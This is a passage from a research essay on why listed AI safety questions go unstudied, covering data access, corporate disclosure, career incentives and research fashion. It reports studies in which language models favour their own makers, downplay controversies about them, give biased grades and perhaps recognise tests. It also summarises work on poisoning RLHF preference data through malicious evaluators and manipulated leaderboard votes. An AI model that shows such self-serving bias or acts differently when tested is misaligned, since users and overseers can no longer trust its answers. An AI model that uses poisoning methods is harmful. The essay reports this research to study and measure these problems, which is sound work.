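| Weights: the network's parameters | 116: how to make attacks that use the network's gradients more efficient | Yes |
| Finetuning | 77: whether finetuning can fundamentally change a network's behaviour | Yes |
| Pretraining data | 87: how to tell whether test questions leaked into the training data | No |
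| Preference data | 94: how to model human preferences better than the standard formula does | No |
| Evaluator instructions | How the framing of instructions affects feedback | No |
| Checkpoints: copies of the model saved during training | 72: how to audit training data using the way the model learned it | No |
| Computing for repeated pretraining | 75: how to change pretraining so that models are easier to interpret | No |

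Anyone who downloads a model's weights can query it, record its activations and, with some computing power, finetune it. Companies can let customers finetune a model without releasing its weights. A researcher with that access could see how the model's behaviour changed, but not what changed inside the network, which question 77 also covers.

Queries are not enough to answer Question 105, because a model's answers don't include the activations a researcher needs. A model encodes a concept linearly if some weighted sum of its activations indicates how strongly the concept is present. To check this, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, records the activations and looks for such a sum.

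The standard formula in question 94 is the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, each answer has a score r, and a person prefers A to B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each gap in score is about 1, so they should prefer A to C about 88% of the time. Testing this prediction requires preference data with enough comparisons of the same answers.

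Question 87 is hard mainly because outsiders can't see a model's training data. With access, they could search the data for exact copies of a test question, but they would still need a method for finding paraphrases and translations. They would also need at least one model with known training data to test that method.

### What open weights make possible

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now close behind the best closed ones. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that the gap averages about four months. Mozilla's own estimate, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, is 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in reporting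 a small gap, but the two estimates agree closely.

Four months is short compared with a doctorate, so a student who begins a study of activations could probably download a model as capable as today's best closed model long before finishing. Open weights therefore remove most of the obstacle to questions 77, 105 and 116, at least when the aim is to learn about language models in general. They help less with questions about a particular product. Two models with the same score may have had very different safety training, so studying the open one can't show whether the closed one has a hidden fault.

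The weights also don't include the training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, requires. A Swiss public consortium, however, has published a model's weights, data and training code, and the developers of Pythia, which Souly and colleagues used, published its intermediate versions. Researchers can use models like these to work on questions 72 and 87, but they can't assume their findings hold for the most capable models.

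In the cases so far, the questions that need only a small open model haven't drawn the most work, as they should have if lack of access were the main reason for neglect. Studying poisoning during pretraining needs some of the most expensive access in the table, yet several teams have done it. Testing whether finetuning for quality and diversity reduces shared failures needs only open models, but a search found no such test. Access may have more effect on who does the work than on whether it gets done. The team that pretrained 72 models included a government institute and Anthropic, and few doctoral students could have matched its budget.

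### Do instructions change what evaluators prefer?

One of the two questions about human evaluators in the RLHF catalogue is how the framing of their instructions affects their feedback. In 2023 Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on this, but that is no longer quite true.

The clearest experiments use a simple game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. In one version, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50.

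Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination and an evaluator compares two paths of three moves each. One heads straight for the destination and scores −3. The other collects a coin, scores −2 and ends six moves away. An evaluator who counts only the points so far will prefer the path with the coin, while one who looks ahead will prefer the direct path because it leads to a total of 45 points instead of 42. The algorithm that learns from these choices has to assume that evaluators use one of these standards, and it may learn the wrong reward function if that assumption is wrong.

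In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups that differed only in the question they saw on the screen. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other wordings shifted people's choices towards the intended standard, but the effect was statistically significant only for some standards and settings.

Teaching people a standard worked better. With ten people in each group, both trained groups followed their standard significantly more closely than the control group did. The effect on the learned reward function was mixed. Data from people trained to judge how far a path fell short of the best play produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's data, but data from people trained to count points did comparatively poorly, even though they had followed their standard. When other participants learned a standard in one game and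 then judged paths in another, only counting points carried over. The researchers suspect that the harder standard had tired people out.

These experiments follow up on the instruction question, but they don't settle it for chatbots because most chatbot answers, unlike paths on a grid, have no known score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that chatbot training mostly uses judgements of single answers, where the differences between their standards largely disappear.

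The closest test with chatbot answers is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of reward models and how their developers collected the training data. The same annotators judged three similar sets of answers with different amounts of help:

| What the annotators had | Improvement in the reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 points |
| The same, plus guidelines and notes on the task | 1.1 points |
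| The full procedure, including search engines and other language models | 3.2 points |

Guidelines may explain some of the increase from 0.4 to 1.1, but the annotators also received other information, including the type of task, how controversial it was and which qualities a good answer should have. A clean test would change only the guidelines.

*AIR* (2025) compares six annotation strategies more systematically. The same strategy gave the best results with two annotators, but both were language models. The comparison is useful for developers who replace people with AI feedback, though it doesn't show how a person would respond to the same change in strategy.

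Other researchers have published or analysed instructions without varying them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) prints the exact instructions for its annotators, who had to rely solely on their own opinions when judging answers. Many other projects give annotators a rubric to follow. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to collect judgements depends on what they are for. Annotators may be extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence or exercising some authority over how the model should behave. A detailed rubric makes sense if they are standing in for the designers, but it could defeat the purpose of asking people for their own views.

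There are good reasons to expect instructions to matter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people often form preferences on the spot, using cues from the context. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people changed their judgements when they believed a learning system would use those judgements. Telling evaluators what their answers are for could therefore affect the data.

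Four searches of preprints found no experiment that randomly assigns people different instructions for judging chatbot answers and compares the results. The searches weren't exhaustive, so the chatbot version of the question is only possibly "untouched".

Lack of access can't fully explain this gap. An outside team could write two sets of instructions, give each to a different group of hired evaluators, and show both groups answers from an open model. Suppose evaluators choose the longer of two answers 50% of the time under one set of instructions and 55% under the other. A study would need about 1,600 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if each person made many judgements, because one person's judgements tend to be alike, but the project would still be modest.

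Outsiders need access to find out how a company's data-collection instructions affected its models. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes these instructions as intricate documents that a company and its data supplier agree on together. It adds that the default contracts often prohibit the buyer from releasing the results openly. OpenAI did publish its instructions for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. But as of 2026, no open model came with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore can't repeat a company's data collection with one instruction changed.

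### Evaluators who poison preference data

The catalogue's other question about evaluators is how feasible it would be for a malicious evaluator to poison the preference data. Rando and Tramèr took this up in their 2023 study, which found RLHF harder to poison than instruction tuning, and they needed only open models and public preference data. Rando also co-wrote the catalogue, so this is another case of a list's author working on a listed question. Other teams followed with further studies, including *PoisonBench* and the sequential-poisoning study.

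*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) studied a related problem on public leaderboards, where visitors vote for the better of two answers. If 10% of the votes were bad, a model could move by up to five places. The bad voters included people who didn't care and people trying to promote a model. The study measured rankings, not the effect of training on the votes. Still, some companies collect similar choices from their users, and Casper and colleagues had warned that user data could be poisoned.

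Public experiments can measure how much poisoned data an attack needs, but companies mostly keep private the facts that determine whether one evaluator could supply that much. Each evaluator supplies 2.5% of the data if 40 people divide the work equally, but 0.1% if 1,000 do. An attacker's chances also depend on how the company selects evaluators and whether several people judge the same pair of answers.

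Neither question about evaluators needs a frontier model for a first answer, so access alone doesn't explain why poisoning was studied more directly. A more likely reason is that researchers can study poisoning by altering some of the choices in an existing preference dataset, whereas to study instructions they have to pay people for new judgements under every wording. According to Lambert, a fairly small commercial contract for preference data costs around $500,000 and takes six weeks, and many new teams avoid collecting human data altogether. The experiment on two sets of instructions would cost far less, but it would still take more work than downloading a dataset.

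The poisoning experiment is also easier to score, because when two sets of instructions produce different preferences, someone still has to decide which are better.

### What companies disclose

Casper and colleagues listed details that companies using RLHF in high-stakes applications should disclose to the public or auditors. The list covers how a company chose and trained its evaluators, which examples they judged, what type of feedback they gave and how often they agreed. It also includes the formula for training the reward model, how that formula treats disagreement between evaluators, and the results of testing both the reward model and the finished language model. Researchers would need several of these details to judge whether a poisoning attack is realistic.

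The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough idea of how much companies now disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators, and a company meets each one by publishing a particular kind of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

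| Detail requested in the RLHF catalogue | Closest result or indicator in the 2025 index |
|---|---|
| Selection and training of evaluators | One indicator covers instructions to data workers; companies generally score poorly on how they acquire data |
| Data used in pretraining | Among the least disclosed topics |
| Training and testing of the reward model | Absent from the key findings |
| Tests of the finished model | Often disclosed, but with little detail on methods and limited outside involvement |
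| Plans for monitoring the model after release | Companies disclose little about the model's use and effects after release |

The index is more specific than the catalogue about the instructions given to evaluators, which it lists as a separate item for companies to disclose. Casper and colleagues wanted companies to describe how they train evaluators but didn't list the instructions separately, although they had identified them as an unstudied influence on the data.

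The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies have withdrawn, because the team changed the indicators and made several harder to meet. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (October 2026), which still treated this edition as current, gives the same warning. But companies also became less willing to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

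Companies that release weights scored higher on average than those that don't, but DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. A researcher can therefore download a DeepSeek or Alibaba model, examine every parameter, and still know little about how the company made it. For closed models, even more basic information can be missing. Google, OpenAI and four others earned no points for information about the model, such as size and architecture.

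The index measures public disclosure, so a company with a low score may still have shown the details to outsiders. Casper and colleagues accepted that companies might show sensitive details privately to auditors. Private disclosure could make a product safer, but it wouldn't help a doctoral student who wanted to study the instructions.

### Answers that companies may already have

Some questions may look neglected because companies answered them but didn't publish the results. The transparency index provides some evidence that companies hold information they haven't yet released. When its researchers asked for reports in 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues. Some of this was simple to provide, such as a statement that the company had not used human labour to create its training data.

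*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found a similar gap in reports on bias, environmental effects and other social impacts. Developers' own reports were sparse and often superficial, and reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but only developers could reliably report matters such as where their data came from and the labour behind content moderation. According to interviews conducted for the paper, companies often gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell a product or satisfy a regulator.

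Both studies concern a company's practices more than the results of experiments. A company can know what it told its evaluators without knowing what difference the wording made. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) uses OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards to trace how the company's stated reasons for its design choices changed. It concludes that current disclosures about RLHF are insufficient to meaningfully evaluate whether deployed models reflect a range of values. A change in a company's stated reasons suggests that its staff learned or reconsidered something, but it doesn't show whether they compared two sets of instructions.

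Judging from Lambert's account of buying preference data, companies very likely do some private testing. The supplier delivers the data in weekly batches, and the company uses the early ones to narrow its goals and improve its methods. It expects to discard more of the early data than the later data because the quality is poor. With half a million dollars at stake, a team has a strong reason to notice when evaluators misunderstand an instruction and to rewrite it.

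This process may still not produce an answer that a researcher would accept. The instructions can change weekly, along with the prompts, the evaluators' experience and the model that writes the answers. If the fifth batch improves the model and the second didn't, the team can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new wording. It may have no reason to find out, since it can get good data without isolating the cause. Companies could therefore know a lot about writing instructions and still have no controlled comparison to publish.

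Companies are also more likely to have answered some of the listed questions privately than others. A company that pays for human judgements benefits directly from giving better instructions to the people who make them. It has less to gain from answering question 113, on how complete a model's explanations must be, unless customers or regulators demand it. Outsiders could learn more by asking companies about specific experiments than by drawing conclusions from a lack of papers. Auditors could ask each company whether it had compared different instructions, what else changed at the same time and whether it would share the result.

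## Career incentives

Career incentives may steer academic researchers much as commercial incentives steer companies. A doctoral student needs publications to get the next job, and working on a listed question can be a poor way to produce them, even if the question is precise, easy to score and needs no special access.

### How a valuable question loses to three short papers

A researcher choosing a problem has to weigh the chance p of a publishable result, the time t it takes, the credit c that success brings, and the loss if the project fails. The expected credit per year is p × c / t. The loss is harder to put into a formula because it depends on how soon the researcher needs a result. A professor can continue a research career after a failed project, but a student whose funding is about to run out may be unable to.

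Suppose a student has two years. They could spend all of it on one large question with a 40% chance of success. Success would earn them as much credit as five ordinary papers and be worth as much to the field as ten. Or they could do three safe eight-month projects, each with an 80% chance of producing an ordinary paper.

| | One large question | Three short projects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected credit | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 | 3 × 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 |
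| Expected value to the field | 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 | 3 × 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 |
| Chance of ending with no paper | 60% | 0.8% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a sensible student can turn down the project that the field needs more. If the large question had a 50% chance of success, its expected credit would rise to 2.5, slightly more than the short projects offer. But a student who needs at least one paper would still face a 50% risk of having none, compared with less than 1% for the short projects.

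If a failed attempt at the large project still has a 70% chance of yielding one ordinary paper, the expected credit rises to 2.42 and the chance of ending with nothing falls to 18%. Anwar and colleagues say that many of their questions can be approached in several ways, so some may be safer choices than their intended size suggests.

A listed question that would take roughly a dissertation to answer doesn't fit most researchers' schedules. The main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each take submissions once a year at different times, so researchers have a deadline about every four months. Fellowships that bring newcomers into AI safety usually last a few months too, so a fellow has to pick either a small part of a listed question or something else.

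### Evidence on safe and risky research

Detailed measurements of this trade-off come from biomedical chemistry. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of medical research. They counted two chemicals as linked if both appeared in the same article, and sorted the links in articles from 1983 to 2008 by whether anyone had published them before.

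Repeated links made up 85.8% of the total, new links between known chemicals 12.4%, and links involving a chemical new to the literature 1.8%. These shares barely changed over the period, even though unexplored links went from 22 times as numerous as known ones in 1983 to 188 times in 2008. Most of the unexplored links may be worthless, but the researchers doubt that this explains the whole pattern.

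Riskier articles earned more citations on average. Those that introduced a new chemical averaged 12.90, those that introduced only a new link averaged 11.00, and those that did neither averaged 8.38. A researcher who cares only about citations would therefore gain by looking for a new link only if the chance of success is at least 76% of a safe project's (8.38 / 11.00). For a new chemical, the figure is 65%. Foster and colleagues think the real chances are lower, which would make the safe strategy the better choice, but they couldn't check because failed projects don't produce articles to count.

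A 2015 study in the *American Sociological Review* found that the winners of 137 scientific prizes had pursued risky links more often than other researchers had. The study suggests that researchers take such risks because they hope for this recognition. The figures are from a preprint of the study.

An article on a new chemical received about 1.5 times as many citations as a safe article, not five times. At that rate, the hypothetical student's large question, with a 40% chance of success, would have an expected credit of 0.6, compared with 2.4 for the short projects.

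Caution can also spread without researchers weighing the risks to their careers. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates how research styles that earn credit become more common over many rounds. Risk-taking was more likely to prevail when successful risky work earned more credit. A supervisor who built a career on short, safe papers may teach students to work the same way.

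Grant reviewers seem to add to the problem. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites evidence that the European Research Council's selection process penalised high-risk proposals.

None of these measurements covers machine-learning research, where a failed experiment may take weeks instead of years, so researchers should have less to lose by taking risks. However, *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* argues that automation lets researchers adapt faster to whatever the system rewards.

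### Who would be rewarded for studying corporate influence?

Working on question 189 in the survey looks like a particularly bad career choice. The question is whether researchers can develop technical tools to measure, detect and counteract technology companies' influence on public opinion. Anwar and colleagues point out that a developer can influence opinion through design choices, such as how a chatbot responds to political questions, with little democratic oversight. They want machine-learning researchers to work on measuring this influence, and to develop standards with social researchers and civil servants for how much of it is legitimate.

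The question of corporate influence falls between two research communities. AI safety researchers mostly study how to keep capable systems under control, including how to prevent a catastrophe. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, and who has power over the technology. A student in either community might worry that colleagues would see the question as somebody else's subject.

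AI safety and AI ethics researchers work largely apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with around 50% if two groups of about equal size paired at random. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

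The two fields are less separate than these figures suggest. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. Keywords are a crude guide to what someone works on, but many of these authors evidently know some of the other field's vocabulary.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score the content of 3,555 papers on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% as "disengaged". They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a paper could get the lowest engagement score just by never mentioning the other field, and many of the disengaged papers may have had no reason to mention it.

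Neither study measures career rewards. Roytburg and Miller counted co-authorships. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that assessing the incentives would take fieldwork beyond the scope of their study, but they note that ethics has two main conferences of its own, both founded in 2018, while safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it. A study of corporate influence could therefore be submitted to an ethics conference, but it is unknown whether publishing it there would help a safety researcher get hired.

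### Researchers studied it anyway

At least two studies, both from 2026, address question 189 directly, which suggests that career incentives did not keep researchers away from it.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down controversies about the companies that made them. They gave 206 negative news stories about seven companies to 21 models made by those companies, using 25 prompts, such as a question about whether the user should boycott the company. Other language models then scored how favourable each answer was, from 1 to 5.

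A raw average would be misleading, because some models are mild about everybody and some stories are worse than others. The researchers therefore fitted this formula to the scores:

score = average + model + story + judge + prompt + θχ + noise

Each named term adjusts for the usual effect of that model, story, judge or prompt. χ is +½ if the story is about the model's own company and −½ if it isn't, so θ is the extra favour a company's models show it. θ can range from −1 to 1.

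| Company | θ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The bias was clear for the first four companies and undetectable for the other three. On the five-point scale, the difference was about 0.6 points for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI, which no user would notice in a single conversation. The researchers had publicly registered their main hypotheses and methods before running the tests, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

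The causes are less clear. The companies may have trained their models to protect the company's image, or the bias may be a side effect, such as of training on text by the company's own employees. Anthropic's models also seem to have more often doubted that a story was real when it was about Anthropic (about 22% of answers, against 9% for other companies). Some of the stories were more recent than the models' training data, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results. At all four companies whose models showed a clear bias, the newest model was the least biased. That could be a real improvement, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

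*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) approached the subject through practical advice. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that the estimate was biased. GPT models showed no bias on this question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The team developed most of its tests on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

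An earlier, much smaller test suggests that the choice of product also matters. *Relative Bias* (2025) asked Meta's chatbot and the open version of the same model, Llama 4, ten questions on sensitive topics about the company. The chatbot's answers differed markedly from other models' answers in a way that suggested evasion, and the open version's did not. Finke and Casper tested Meta's models without the chatbot, which may be one reason they found nothing.

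These studies are follow-up work, but they show no sign of having taken their questions from the lists. *Corporate Loyalty* cites neither the RLHF catalogue nor the survey, even though Stephen Casper was the first author of the catalogue and a major contributor to the survey. The study had only two authors, who published it in September 2026 using news stories collected at the end of April. Work on part of a supposedly dissertation-sized question had therefore taken them about five months after collecting the stories, roughly the length of a long fellowship.

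### The parts that remain

Question 189 covers much more than measuring biased answers. To show that companies shape public opinion, someone would also have to measure whether these answers change what readers believe. Finke and Casper cite evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions, but didn't test whether a 0.14-point difference in tone affects a company's reputation.

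Counteracting the influence has had less attention. Betley and colleagues came close in one experiment, where coding agents graded answers labelled with the names of the models that had supposedly written them. All the answers came from the same model, but Claude Code gave higher scores to those labelled as an older Claude model than to those labelled GPT-4o. Telling it to grade fairly removed its bias, but the same instruction didn't work on OpenAI's agent, Codex. The instruction would also be a weak safeguard for the public, since few people will think to ask for fairness when they don't know there is a problem. *The Invisible Hand* (2025), a study of a related bias, found that 87% of participants failed to notice when a model had replaced one company's service with another's in their code.

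Agreeing on limits to legitimate influence is harder to fit into a career than the other work discussed here. It would involve months of meetings with civil servants, and a standard that several institutions wrote together may bring each contributor little credit. A machine-learning student can publish a measurement of bias without settling what those limits should be.

Question 190, from the same part of the survey, concerns corporate power over academia, policy and research, and may be a stronger test of career incentives. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that the large majority of AI researchers have received money from big technology companies. Many of the people qualified to answer the question would therefore be investigating their own funders or future employers. The question may be "untouched", but confirming that would require a documented search for follow-up work.

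### One reward function for a diverse society

One problem in the RLHF catalogue also crosses disciplines but has attracted a research community. Casper and colleagues point out that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society. Suppose 60% of people prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer gentle ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model trained on everyone's choices will score blunt answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A language model trained hard to maximise that score will be blunt with everybody, so 40% of users will always get the style they like less. Collecting more data won't change this, because it only makes the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

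A developer could avoid this by learning a separate reward function for each group or letting users choose. Research on such methods is now called pluralistic alignment, and NeurIPS hosted a workshop on it in 2024, the year after the catalogue came out. Later work on individual preferences includes *Personalized RewardBench* and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

Questions that cross disciplines can evidently still draw follow-up work. Pluralistic alignment raises old problems in political philosophy, such as whose preferences should count and what to do when they conflict, but machine-learning researchers can work on it without solving them. A dataset of people's disagreements, a way to learn several reward functions and a benchmark for comparing them can each be a separate paper at a conference their colleagues already attend. Companies also have a commercial reason to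 want chatbots that suit different users, whereas a tool that exposes a chatbot's loyalty to its maker is more useful to the company's critics than to the company.

The comparison is rough, because researchers had several more months to work on the pluralism problem and nobody has counted the studies of each question in the same way. On both subjects, though, researchers have published work on the parts that look most like ordinary machine learning. Career incentives may have less effect on whether anyone studies a listed question than on which part of it they study.

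### Can funders change the choice?

A grant can change a student's incentives by paying for help that shortens the project, adding prestige to a success, and covering a salary long enough that one failure doesn't end a career. In the earlier example, two more years of guaranteed funding would leave the student's expected credit at 2.0 but make the 60% chance of failure much less frightening.

Money can also go to researchers who needed little persuasion. *Corporate Loyalty* had funding from AISST, a student AI safety group at Harvard, and doesn't seem to have been delayed by a lack of large grants. The evidence on novel proposals suggests that funders may also be cautious. If reviewers mark down risky projects, a call for proposals on a neglected topic may mostly fund the safest work on it.

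Open Philanthropy's call for technical AI safety research and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, both funding programmes launched in 2025, offer a chance to test this. A list of their grants would show which topics they funded, but not whether the money changed what anyone worked on, because some researchers may have planned the work already, as with the medical priority lists.

A better test would also track the applicants who narrowly missed funding. Suppose 27 of 30 funded teams publish a study of their question, and so do 20 of the 30 teams just below the cutoff. The funder could claim 27 successes, but the money would have added only about seven studies. If only five of the unfunded teams published, it would have added about 22. Funders hold the records needed for this comparison, including the rejected proposals that outsiders never see.

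## Shifts in research fashion and in the technology

Before paying for answers to questions from 2023 or 2024, a funder should check that the questions still matter. New papers on a question may have stopped appearing because research fashion changed, in which case the question is as important as ever and still worth funding, or because developers stopped building the kind of system it concerns, which makes it obsolete.

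A simple way to tell whether a listed question still matters is to check whether its answer would change what a developer does today. The RLHF catalogue includes the question of how long to train a language model before collecting fresh human judgements. If reward models quickly become unreliable, a developer should buy preference data in many small batches, but if they stay reliable, one large batch may be enough. The question therefore still matters to developers who buy preference data, but not to those whose models learn only from automatic tests of their code.

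The test needs adjusting for some questions. The person who would act on the answer may be a regulator or an auditor. If nobody uses a method yet, the relevant decision is whether to adopt it. A theoretical question can fail the test for years and then matter for a later kind of system, so failing shows only that no current decision depends on the answer.

### What conference papers were about

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) mainly examined how AI research treats harm to Black people, but it also provides some of the best figures on how the topics of safety papers changed over time. The study collected 69,344 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 69,290 that had a usable abstract. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning.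 A second pass removed papers in which safety was only a minor concern, and assigned a main topic to each of the remaining 2,182 safety papers.

The counts for the topic groups below are calculated from the published shares.

| Topic group | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share, 2025 | Papers, 2020 | Papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% | 19 | about 417 |
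| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% | 6 | 8 |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 60% | 6 | about 770 |
| All safety papers | 100% | 100% | 34 | 1,282 |

Interpretability's share fell by more than 20 percentage points while the number of papers grew about 22-fold. Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what goals and good decisions are for an artificial agent. Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared", but the number of papers on it rose from six to eight. The conferences also grew, so the topic's share of all accepted papers fell by about half. There is no sign here that researchers abandoned it.

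The 2020 figures are also uncertain. Silva and Oduro warn that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 safety papers, and 2020 had only 34, so reclassifying one paper would move a share by three percentage points. If those 34 papers were a random sample, the underlying share could be from about 8% to 34% for agent foundations and from 40% to 71% for interpretability. The 2025 shares are below these ranges, so both topics probably lost share, but the size of the decline is uncertain.

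Silva and Oduro's results also depend on their narrow definition of safety. They classed as safety research only 27.3% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed that way in their study of the divide between safety and ethics. The sorting by topic was fairly consistent, with a second language model assigning papers to the same topic group 85% of the time. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, journals and preprints, where a theorist may be more likely to publish.

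Even perfect figures wouldn't separate the effects of fashion from those of technology. Silva and Oduro connect the growth in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), alignment training and safeguards with the spread of chatbots. Researchers had few chatbots to attack in 2020, so some of the shift was a sensible response to new systems. Conference papers don't closely follow public debate. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers covered scheming, biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities or the control of untrustworthy models.

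Alignment training, which includes RLHF, was among the topics that grew, so a general loss of interest in the subject can't explain why some of the catalogue's questions went unanswered.

### RLHF as an assistance game

One of the catalogue's less familiar requests is to study RLHF as an assistance game. In this kind of game, a person and a machine act in the same world and share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine can learn by watching the person or by asking, which counts as one of its actions. Casper and colleagues particularly wanted to know whether RLHF converges on what people want, and how the rate of feedback and different patterns of evaluator error affect it.

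Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that a user wants a short report and a 30% chance that they want a long one. The right length scores 10 points and the wrong one scores 0, so guessing "short" scores 7 on average. Asking loses 1 point for the time it takes, so it scores 9 if the user always answers correctly. If the user answers wrongly a fraction e of the time, asking and following the answer scores 10(1 − e) − 1 on average, which beats guessing only when e is below 20%. Repeating the question helps if the user's errors are random, but not if they misunderstand it the same way every time.

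In the general version, the pair tries to maximise

J = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the actions of the human and the machine, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The person knows θ, which describes the goal, and the machine has to infer it. Fooling the person doesn't increase the machine's reward, because R depends on the real goal, not on the person's approval.

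*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in a building game based on Minecraft, in which only the person, not the assistant, can see the plan of a house. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20.

The team first tried PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and cost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the rewards and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses those predictions to search through possible moves. These are the results with a simulated person and houses that the assistants had not seen in training:

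| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Actions by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also reduced the number of actions needed by real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case it had built the walls too high. When the player removed a single block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

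The work by Laidlaw and colleagues is related to the catalogue's request but doesn't fulfil it. Casper and colleagues wanted to use assistance games to analyse RLHF, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues propose them as a replacement. Their main comparisons are with PPO and supervised training, not with RLHF under different rates of error or feedback. They suggest how a version for language models might work but leave it to future research. Anca Dragan co-wrote both papers, so this is another case of someone working on a topic from a list they helped write.

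Theorists are also still interested in assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proposes a way for both players to learn in communication games, a special case of assistance games. It describes as open the problem of designing learning algorithms that provably play assistance games optimally. Outside this literature, Lang and colleagues answered part of the request about evaluator errors by working out what happens when evaluators misjudge events they can't see.

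A single search for studies of language models is not enough to show that the catalogue's request is "untouched". But if the request was neglected, fashion is probably not the main reason. Laidlaw and colleagues give two technical reasons why assistance games are still "poorly studied". Planning under uncertainty about the goal is computationally very hard, and the method needs an accurate model of how people behave. RLHF also requires assumptions about people, but a developer can start with a simple one, that they usually choose the better answer.

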